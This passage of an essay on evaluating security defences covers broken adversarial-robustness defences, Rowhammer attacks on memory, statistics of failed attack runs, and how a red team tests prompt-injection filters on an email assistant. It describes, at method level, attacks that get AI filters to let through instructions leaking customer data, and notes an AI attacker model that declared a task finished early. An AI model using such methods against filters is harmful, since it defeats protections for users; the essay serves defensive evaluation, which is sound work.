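| First | The test replaced the real gradient with a rough estimate that it didn't need | Use the real gradient | 0% robust accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A new step rounded the pixel values, and its gradient pointed the wrong way | Use an estimate in place of the faulty gradient | 0% on CIFAR-10; 79% on digits |
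| Third, late May 2024 | Another rounding step made the gradient zero everywhere | Ignore the rounding during the search, then restore it for scoring | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Unknown; following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores about 10% |

Each fix took at most one line of code, but no single fix would have worked in every case. The estimated gradient ruined the attack on the first release but was necessary for the attack on the second. This supports the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

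The protection behind the 79% on digits came from the new step in the second release, which rounded every pixel to fully black or fully white. Researchers had shown in 2017 that this step alone leaves attackers a success rate of about 13%. With the rest of SABRE added, Carlini's attack succeeded 21% of the time, so the rest of SABRE seems to have weakened the protection.

Diallo and Patras replied to an advance copy of Carlini's criticisms, and he printed the reply in full. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to SABRE filtering noisier inputs more strongly, so that attacked recordings came out cleaner than untouched ones. That could happen in principle, and the higher accuracy alone wouldn't have settled the matter, but the working attacks did. On the impossible result, they accepted the reasoning but said that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations".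 That is true, but it concedes the main point, that the high figure measured the attack's failure to find a change that anyone can describe in a sentence.

They also said that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant picking the most effective of several existing attacks, and that designing new attacks for SABRE was outside the scope of their work. A reader of the original claim would probably not have guessed this.

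Carlini's account also has gaps. His CIFAR-10 result for the second release comes from a model he trained himself, because the designers hadn't supplied one. He doesn't know why the gradient of the fourth release points backwards, and he says the designers declined to check the pictures his last attack produced. These gaps don't make it likely that SABRE works, but it would be useful for someone else to repeat the final attack.

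### Planting a known weakness

Warning signs help only when something goes visibly wrong. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a test that doesn't depend on this. They build a copy of the defence with a known weakness and check whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence holds.

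For an image classifier, the test goes like this:

1. Take one picture and make many altered copies of it. Most copies are well inside the limit on changes, and at least one is right at the limit.
2. Keep the whole defended classifier except its last layer. Train a new last layer that sorts the copies into two classes, with the original picture and the slightly altered copies in one and the copies at the limit in the other.
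3. Check that the new classifier sorts all of these copies perfectly, and skip the picture if it doesn't. Each copy at the limit is now a successful attack by construction, because it stays within the rules and gets a different label from the original.
4. Run the team's attack on the original picture, exactly as in the real test, and record whether it finds any permitted change that switches the label.
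5. Try about as many random changes as the attack used, to see how hard the weakness is to find by luck.
6. Repeat for many pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues expect an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

The test's difficulty needs adjusting. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy, and passing it doesn't show that the attack is good. If the weakness is too well hidden, even a good attack will miss it. The researchers suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random changes at that setting.

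Some defences also include a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. For these, the researchers run the test twice. In the first run, the attack has to find a change that the detector misses, and in the second, one that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first run by accident but should fail the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The other two had not yet been broken, so they are better evidence of what the test can do.

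Sarkar and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy of about 60% for the first defence. The original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. With the bug fixed and more steps allowed, the attack found the weakness every time and cut the real defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less. The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector that the original attack had ignored. A new attack on the classifier and detector together reduced robust accuracy from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

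The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, someone had used a sound attack wrongly, trying to move each picture away from the classifier's label instead of the correct one. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted-weakness test can't catch this error, because its special classifier makes no mistakes before the attack.

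All 13 original evaluations were therefore unsound, so the experiment gives a good idea of how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but a poor one of how often it would reject a good one. The stronger attacks that later broke these defences provide a little evidence about wrongful rejections. Nine of them passed the test and four failed, though even those four had done serious damage to the real defence. An attack that fails the test can therefore still prove that a defence is broken, but it can't support a claim that the defence holds.

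This is also the test on which the original evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere* did badly.

A red team could adapt the idea to the mail filter by making a copy with a known gap, such as never inspecting calendar invitations, and running the usual attack on it without mentioning the gap. The gap should resemble a mistake that a real filter might make. If the copy let through any message containing one secret word, no reasonable attack would find the gap, so missing it wouldn't be evidence about the team's ability. Random messages would again provide the baseline.

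### Rowhammer

Hardware makers have also concluded too early that a defence holds. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so many times that neighbouring rows leak faster and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. The program can take control of the computer by flipping the right bits in these neighbouring rows, which it never accesses directly. In early tests, about 85% of DDR3-generation memory modules were vulnerable.

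For the next generation, DDR4, manufacturers added a defence called Target Row Refresh, which detects rows that a program reads unusually often and gives their neighbours extra refreshes. The leading manufacturers advertised the new memory as free of Rowhammer. They didn't publish how the defence worked, so customers had to trust this claim.

Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, began by running the standard attacks on 42 recent DDR4 modules, and no bits flipped. A team that stopped there would have had a respectable sample in support of the manufacturers' claim.

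Instead, the researchers investigated why the attacks failed. They switched the defence off using a memory controller that let them choose each command sent to the chips, and the bits flipped again, so only the defence had been protecting the memory. The newer memory was more vulnerable than the old: in some chips, 45,000 activations of a row were enough to flip bits, compared with about 139,000 for DDR3.

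They then worked out how the defence chose which rows to protect. The standard attacks read one or two rows over and over, but the researchers found that reading many rows in turn, as many as 19 in some cases, could get past the defence, presumably because the chip can't track them all. Manufacturers had implemented the defence in different ways, so the researchers wrote a program that tries many such patterns without needing to know how a particular chip works. It flipped bits in 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three main manufacturers, and in 5 of 13 phones.

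The other 29 modules survived that program. They may have had better defences, or the program may not have tried the right pattern. Since the first verdict had turned out to be wrong, it would be rash to call these modules safe.

The same thing happened with DDR5. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, confirm that DDR5 resisted Rowhammer better in practice. They found that its defence has far fewer blind spots than the DDR4 versions, spread over a much longer cycle of refreshes, so an attack has to stay precisely synchronised with the chip. Their attack corrects its own timing when it slips. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the result as the first use of Rowhammer to gain full control of a standard desktop computer with DDR5. The attack took less than two minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against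 DDR5*.

DDR5 chips can correct some errors themselves, but The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this doesn't stop Rowhammer.

However, the evidence does not show that DDR5 in general is broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the researchers tested one type of AMD processor with 15 modules from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. The attack worked on all 15, which is strong evidence about SK Hynix memory of that kind and much weaker evidence about other makes. Other researchers have moved on to the memory of graphics processors. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* cites several such attacks from 2025 and 2026, and *GPUThor* (2026) describes one on graphics processors with error-correcting memory.

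### Whether every defence falls to an unlimited attacker

A defender might object that all these exercises were unfair, because clever people with enough time, computing power and prize money will beat any defence. On this view, their success proves little about whether a defence is worth having.

The premise is wrong in some cases. Adversarial training withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it and its variants had still not been broken. Good encryption also withstands attackers with enormous budgets, because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can supply. Nasr and colleagues use this comparison to explain why they assumed plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day.

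The attackers also worked within limits. The attacks on image classifiers kept to the size of change that the designers had chosen. Successful attacks on language models often needed few tries. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 to 46 tries, depending on the defence. An attacker who is allowed to send the company's assistant 100 emails could make that many tries.

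But that attacker may not have the same access. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each try. Claim (b) assumes an attacker who doesn't receive that score, so these results make the claim less plausible but don't refute it.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether defences work, and explicitly not how hard they are to beat. An owner usually wants to know both. In the competition, 11.1% of the entries against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% with it. If those rates reflect the real difficulty, attackers needed about 28 times as many attempts per success with MELON, and "people beat MELON" leaves out that useful information.

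These rates may not reflect how much effort an attack takes. On one version of GPT-5, the rate was higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). With PromptGuard, it was higher on five of the six models. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who entered each challenge and how often. The prizes also rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept sending in shorter versions. Measuring effort properly would take a separate experiment that records how many tries and hours comparable attackers need for a first success with and without the defence.

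Even a defence that is very hard to break may not protect anyone for long if attackers can share what they find. Frigo and colleagues needed special equipment to understand the DDR4 defence, but afterwards a program could search for working patterns on an ordinary computer. The relevant question for the owner is how hard the attack is to use once somebody has published it.

The best reply to the objection is to specify the claim's scope and how much effort an attack takes. One successful attack is enough to disprove "The filter stops prompt injection." A team could instead test the claim that "the filter raises the median number of emails that a skilled outsider needs from 10 to 200", which individual successes would not disprove. Nasr and colleagues allow that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tried. A florist who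 mostly receives copied scams might reasonably buy such a filter, but a law firm with determined enemies would need to know how long 200 emails would delay them.

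## How much a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose the red team's attack program has passed the planted-weakness test, and the team then sends 300 attack emails through the real mail filter and all of them fail. The filter may be unbeatable, or it may let through one such email in 500. If the attempts are independent, a short calculation shows which success rates the result makes implausible.

### The bound from zero successes

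Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

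For 300 failures, the shortcut gives 1% and the exact formula 0.99%. For 520 failures, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one success in 174 attempts. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.)

The probability that the true rate is below 1% depends on the test results and on what people had reason to believe beforehand, so the bound doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. If the last ten filters from this seller were useless, 300 failed attacks should reassure the company less than if those filters had all worked.

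### Success over many tries

Claim (b) gives the attacker 100 emails, so even a success rate below 1% per email can matter. At 1%, the chance that at least one email succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So 300 failures don't rule out an attacker who gets a customer's address nearly two times out of three.

After *n* failures, the bound on an attacker's chance of success in *K* tries is 1 − 0.05^(*K*/*n*).

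| Failed attempts | Bound for one try | Bound for an attacker with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,900 | 0.05% | 5.0% |

The first row is the most worrying. A team that sends the 100 emails the threat model allows, fails, and then stops has ruled out only attackers who would succeed more than 95% of the time.

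CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises evaluators to try each attack more than once. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, reports that in CAISI's own tests of attacks on AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated the attacks.

These formulas also assume that every goal is equally hard, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold otherwise. For example, if 100 goals each have a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker with 100 tries per goal will achieve about 63 of them. If attacks on one goal always succeed and attacks on the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but the attacker will achieve only one goal.

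Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by estimating how the chance of success varies between goals. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If *A* is the share of goals achieved within *n* tries, their forecast for a larger number *N* is

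1 − (1 − *A*)(*n*/*N*)^α,

where α describes how many goals are very hard. A small α means that many goals almost never succeed, so extra tries help slowly. With *A* = 40% after 100 tries and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 76%. Forecasts from 100 tries missed the measured rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.25 or 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), against about 12 for a simpler method. The researchers also found an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that did worse than a rival on the first try and better by the fifteenth.

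The method needs some successes to estimate α, so it can't help a team that has none.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur weighs test results with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, which has an interest in people valuing testing, but the formulas are simple enough for anyone to check.

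Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% of prompts, which its owner considers unsafe, or 0.05%, which the owner accepts. A suite of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of producing no harmful answers at the higher rate and a 77.1% chance at the lower rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 59.4/77.1, or 0.77, so an owner who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. To have less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers at the 0.1% rate, the owner would need 2,995 prompts.

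The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of rates. In each row, the safe rate is half the unsafe one, and the owner's starting probability is 50%.

| Unsafe rate | Chance that the system is unsafe after 0 failures in 520 | After 1 failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

In the bottom rows, a single harmful answer moves the estimate further from 50% than a run with none does, while in the top rows it moves the estimate less. By Kaur's formula, the two effects are equal at an unsafe rate of about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, harmful answers are common enough that seeing none is surprising.

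In the top rows, however, both results favour the safer rate, so the run of failed attacks isn't outweighing contrary evidence. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should produce about five failures in 520, so seeing only one is evidence for the safer rate. The two results conflict, with the run of failed attacks the stronger evidence, only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A single valid success refutes the claim that no permitted attack succeeds, however many other attacks fail.

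The same reasoning applies to a whole attack campaign, such as a skilled tester working through 100 emails. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of weak to strong is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. In the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence.

Now suppose the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against weak and strong filters alike, perhaps because the testers are using an administrator's account. The ratio is 1 whether the campaign succeeds or fails, so neither result helps distinguish a strong filter from a weak one. An attack that fails against everything, like the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, is equally uninformative. Testers can't detect either problem from an attack success rate alone.

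Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. A team can estimate the first by planting weaknesses in copies of the filter and attacking those copies. Estimating the second requires a filter already known to be good enough, which the team may not have.

### When attempts are not independent

Attempts most often fail to be independent because many of them are variants of one idea. Suppose the 300 emails contain 12 ideas in 25 wordings each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made only 12 independent attempts, and the bound is 22% instead of 1%. If the correlation between wordings of an idea is only 0.1, the standard correction divides 300 by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves about 88 attempts and a bound of roughly 3%. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters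 for the final figure.

When every attack in a run fails, the team can't use that run to estimate how strongly the attacks are correlated, because the outcomes don't vary. It has to estimate the correlation from an earlier run in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a high value.

Even careful reports can leave the unit of counting unclear. In 2023, Anthropic reported that it had sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts from its model Claude 2, and that 4 of the prompts had drawn a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

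Attempts in an adaptive search are also not independent, because each one depends on the results of the previous ones. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred connected probes as one trial, and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, does the same. A second trial starts again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. By this count, one failed campaign gives a bound of 95%, ten give 26%, and 59 give just under 5%. Those 59 campaigns contain 5,900 emails, the same number as in the last row of the first table, but the bound no longer requires the emails within a campaign to be independent.

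This is no reason to stop testers from learning, which makes them better attackers even though it produces fewer independent trials.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that shows how much learning can matter. Participants knew which defence they faced and sent emails to a simulated assistant, much like the company's, to make it send a message without permission. In the first phase, 292 teams made about 371,000 submissions, of which roughly 3,000 (0.8%) succeeded. But in the scenario where attackers had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried to beat a text classifier eventually did, as did 17% of the teams that tried to beat all the defences combined.

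The researchers prefer the share of teams because the rate per submission depends on which challenge teams learned on. A team might fail hundreds of times on one challenge before finding a trick that works, then solve the next within a few tries using the same trick.

They also counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker, which looks for signs inside the model that its task has changed, and 506 against a language model that judged each email. The spreads around these averages were ±426, ±519 and ±948. If every submission had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier it was almost five times as large, assuming the ± figures are standard deviations. Some teams must have succeeded after very few submissions and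 others only after a great many, so a calculation with one fixed *p* would describe hardly any of them.

These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed. But a few very long efforts may have raised them, and the typical successful team may have needed far fewer tries. Either way, one team's 100 failures against the language-model judge would be weak evidence that the judge works.

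### One failed run against a weak target

In the contest, nobody knew in advance which defences could be broken. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) avoided that uncertainty by using a server with three deliberately weak services. Four language models each made 100 attempts to break into all three, with the same instructions and up to 25 steps per attempt. The last column below shows how many independent runs a team would need for the chance that none breaks into all three services to drop below 5%.

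| Attacking model | Runs with full success, out of 100 | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 2 |

A team that ran the first model once would have had a three in four chance of falling short, even though the target had no real defence. Erdem cites a survey in which earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times, and recommends at least 30 runs. Even 30 is not many for a "holds" verdict, since 30 clean runs give an upper bound of 9.5% on the attack's success rate.

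The reasons for the failures are as useful as the counts. In 52 runs, the qwen model announced that it had finished before it had broken into every service, which is premature closure by the attacker. GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23 runs. It broke into at least one service in every run, so a team that asked only whether an attacker could get in would have counted no failures for it.

All 39 of Claude's failures came from runs in which Anthropic's overloaded servers had returned errors, which an early draft of the paper wrongly described as safety refusals. Every run that the errors didn't cut short succeeded, so the failures are evidence about the servers, not about the target's security. The errors also came in clusters. Claude broke into the web service in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, and a team that tested only while the servers were overloaded could have seen several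 failures in a row.

The experiment used one simple target and one set of instructions, and Claude was mistakenly run at a higher randomness setting than the others. The percentages would differ with other targets, instructions or settings.

### A stopping rule written before testing

A team that decides when to stop after seeing results can get almost any bound it wants. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the team wants to report that it is lower. If the team plans to send 299 emails and report this only if all of them fail, it has a 5% chance of making a false report. If it also lets itself continue to 473 emails after one success, because one success in 473 would support the same claim, the chance of a false report rises to almost 8%. A third chance would raise it further.

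Restarting the count after each success is worse, because a team that dismisses every success as a fluke will eventually see 300 failures in a row, after about 1,900 emails on average.

Comparisons have the same weakness. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports 2,000 simulated comparisons in a card game where there was no real effect. Checking continuously and stopping at the first favourable result produced a claimed effect in 61% of them. Some statistical methods allow people to check results at any time. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose one that repeatedly predicts whether the full planned test would reach a significant result, and stops when that is likely enough. A small red team will probably find it easier to fix the numbers in advance.

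For claim (b), the rule might look like this:

1. One trial is a campaign of up to 100 emails by a tester or program that has seen no results from other campaigns. It ends early only if the assistant reveals a customer's address.
2. The team will test five attack families: published attack texts, requests disguised as ordinary business, instructions hidden in attachments, text in unusual languages or encodings, and an automated adaptive search.
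3. Each family gets 59 campaigns, or 295 in all. If none succeeds, the bound is 5% for every family separately.
4. An email that never reaches the filter doesn't count. If a family's attack misses a weakness planted in a copy of the filter, its clean results don't count either.
5. One confirmed leak refutes the claim. If the seller then repairs the filter, testing of the new version starts from zero.
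6. If an email gets past the filter and the assistant starts to obey it, that family gets another 59 campaigns, even if no address leaks.
7. A new version of the filter, a new model behind it, or a newly published kind of attack reopens the question.

The third item requires many campaigns because a real attacker can choose the best family. With 12 campaigns per family, the team could still report a bound of about 5% for all 60 together, but this would apply only to an attacker who picked a family at random. The bound for each family separately would be 22%. Software can run hundreds of campaigns cheaply. If the company can afford only ten by skilled people, it should report the 26% bound for those separately.

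The amount of testing required also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If using an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the owner should go ahead only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Kaur calculates that an owner who starts from even odds needs 915 clean trials to reach that threshold when distinguishing a 1% failure rate from half that rate, and 9,204 when distinguishing a 0.1% rate from half that rate. For very rare harms, no practical number of random prompts is enough, and the owner needs other evidence.

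### Attacks that nobody has thought of

A bound on the success rate covers only the kinds of attack that the team sampled, because Chouldechova and colleagues define a success rate relative to a stated distribution of attacks. In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) use the same zero-success formula to test processors for leaks of secret data. They state that they assume a fixed attack strategy and make no claims about unknown attacks.

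In the DDR4 tests by Frigo and colleagues, the standard attacks failed on all 42 modules, which gives an upper bound of 6.9% on their success rate, but new access patterns worked on 31% of the same modules. The bound was correct for the standard attacks, and testing another thousand modules with them would only have lowered it.

A stopping rule can allow for unexpected attacks by reserving some of the budget for testers who may try anything within the threat model. Their failures don't tighten the bound for the five families, and the team can't calculate a meaningful bound for "anything" because nobody knows what share of the possible ideas the testers tried. But if one of their attacks succeeds, the team has a sixth family to test.

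## Ruling on a dispute between attackers and defenders

The seller and the red team can run every check described so far and still disagree about what the results mean, and somebody then has to rule. A red team can borrow methods that psychologists, intelligence analysts and the people who catalogue software flaws have developed for handling disputes, though there is less evidence for some of them than their reputations suggest.

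### The procedure

Once the two sides have split the dispute into claims with stated limits, six steps remain:

1. Freeze the version. The seller hands over one copy of the filter with its settings, and nobody changes it or the model behind it until the ruling. A repaired filter gets a ruling of its own. Otherwise the seller can answer each successful attack with a new release, as the designers of SABRE did three times.
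2. Have each side write down, for every claim, a result that would change its mind. If the red team can't name any result that would count against (f), the judge should ask for a different wording before anyone pays for tests.
3. Exchange code, logs and saved outputs, including those of failed attempts. Fort found the bug in the attack on his defence by reading the red team's code. If the seller considers part of the filter a trade secret, only the judge needs to see that part.
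4. Agree on the judge and the deciding test. The agreement should cover the sample, the counting rule and the ruling that each possible result would lead to.
5. Rule on each claim separately.
6. Publish the reasons, including the version, the evidence and what would reopen the question. While the filter is in service, the judge can describe an attack's design and result without printing text that others could copy.

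If the whole disagreement is about one attack that takes five minutes to rerun, the two sides should just rerun it.

### Five possible rulings

| Ruling | When the judge should give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | A test that could have gone against the claim favoured it by the agreed margin |
| Refuted | Valid evidence, within the claim's limits, contradicts it |
| Undecided | Somebody has relevant evidence, but it fits both the claim and its opposite |
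| Untested | Nobody has run a test that bears on the claim |
| Outside the stated scope | The evidence concerns an attacker, asset or version that the claim doesn't cover |

The rulings "undecided" and "untested" are easy to confuse, and neither means that the claim is half true. An undecided claim usually needs more data of the same kind, while an untested one needs a test that nobody has run yet.

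A judge may also find that one side has withheld evidence. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), which proposes a scale for grading the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy, treats inaccessible or withheld evidence as a finding in itself. A judge could do the same by writing "untested, because the seller refused to release the logs", which is much more informative than "untested".

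### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up an early protocol, which Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* to study the conjunction fallacy.

After reading about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake, called the conjunction effect, because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller more than their idea of a bank teller.

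Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording was partly to blame. When asked how many of 100 people like Linda are "bank tellers and feminists", some readers may count everyone who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues. A higher estimate would then be no mistake. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the effect would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each description went to a different group of students, so no student could compare them directly.

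| Experiment | Other items each student had to estimate | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The figures are average estimates out of 100. The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed removing the extra item (high school teachers), and his prediction came true. Kahneman proposed adding five extra items and having students rank everything first, and the effect came back. Nobody had predicted that the two phrases would give similar results when there were extra items and different results when there were none. Both men had also expected a third phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists", to remove the effect, but in the first experiment it didn't. So a point both sides agree on may also be worth testing, if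 the test takes little effort.

Hertwig and Kahneman never agreed on an explanation for the effect, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one of its causes, and Kahneman accepted that people can overcome it under some conditions. The results of a later replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, were closer to Kahneman's position.

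Several of the protocol's rules would suit a security dispute:

- The arbiter records each side's predictions, and how each would interpret an unwelcome result, so that nobody can misremember them later.
- Everyone accepts in advance that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. In the mail filter dispute, the seller would get one further test and the red team one, and then the judge would rule.
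- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
- The work has deadlines, because delay tends to cause quarrels.

Evidence that this works better than an exchange of hostile papers is limited. Mellers and colleagues describe a single dispute in which they took part themselves, and nobody can know what ordinary replies would have achieved. Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, as an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges.

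Mellers ran the study and settled disagreements about its design, but she didn't have to declare a winner, because psychologists can leave a question open for twenty years. Someone ruling on a security dispute may have to declare one, because the company may need to decide by Friday whether to renew a contract.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach analysts a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer set out in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help choose between them, so the analyst discards it. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks how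 far that choice depends on a few doubtful items, and lists future observations that would change it.

For a run of failed attacks on the mail filter, part of the grid might look like this:

| Evidence | The filter is strong | The attack is weak | The attack code is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 attack emails failed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The same emails succeed with the filter off | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
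| The attack found a weakness planted in a copy of the filter | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |

The 300 failures are the most impressive item and do nothing to separate the three explanations. The planted weakness does most of that work.

Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method "proven" and recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They gave a randomly chosen half of the analysts a half-day of training in the method, then told them to use it. The others worked however they liked.

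The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), 12 facts about the man, such as his language, and how common each one was in every tribe. Combining the population shares with the facts gave the Conda tribe as the right answer, with a probability of 46%. The next most likely tribe had a probability of 31%.

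| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the facts consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
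| Gave a final answer that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some totals are below 25 because some participants wrote too little to assess. The trained analysts were more thorough in several ways but no more accurate, and both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The method doesn't use population shares, which probably explains why so few trained analysts used them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) report in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that the trained group also gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities.

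The trial's groups were so small that the method could have raised or lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points and still produced these figures. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each explanation, so the trial mostly measured what people do after half a day's training. This may be typical, since people in the experiment *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) also seem to have applied the method badly.

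Dhami and colleagues argue that the method is unlikely to do better on real problems, which are messier. Their argument isn't entirely convincing, because their task supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether the method helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. Missing an explanation is the main danger in premature closure.

A judge can reasonably use the grid as a checklist, but shouldn't rule by counting its entries. The judge should also record how similar defences have fared, which plays the same role as the population shares. Most of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed badly, so a new defence of the same kind needs stronger evidence than the grid alone would suggest.

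### Disputed vulnerabilities

The CVE list is a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own number. Nearly 500 organisations, called numbering authorities, can add records, including some that make the software concerned. The authorities often disagree about whether a fault is a vulnerability.

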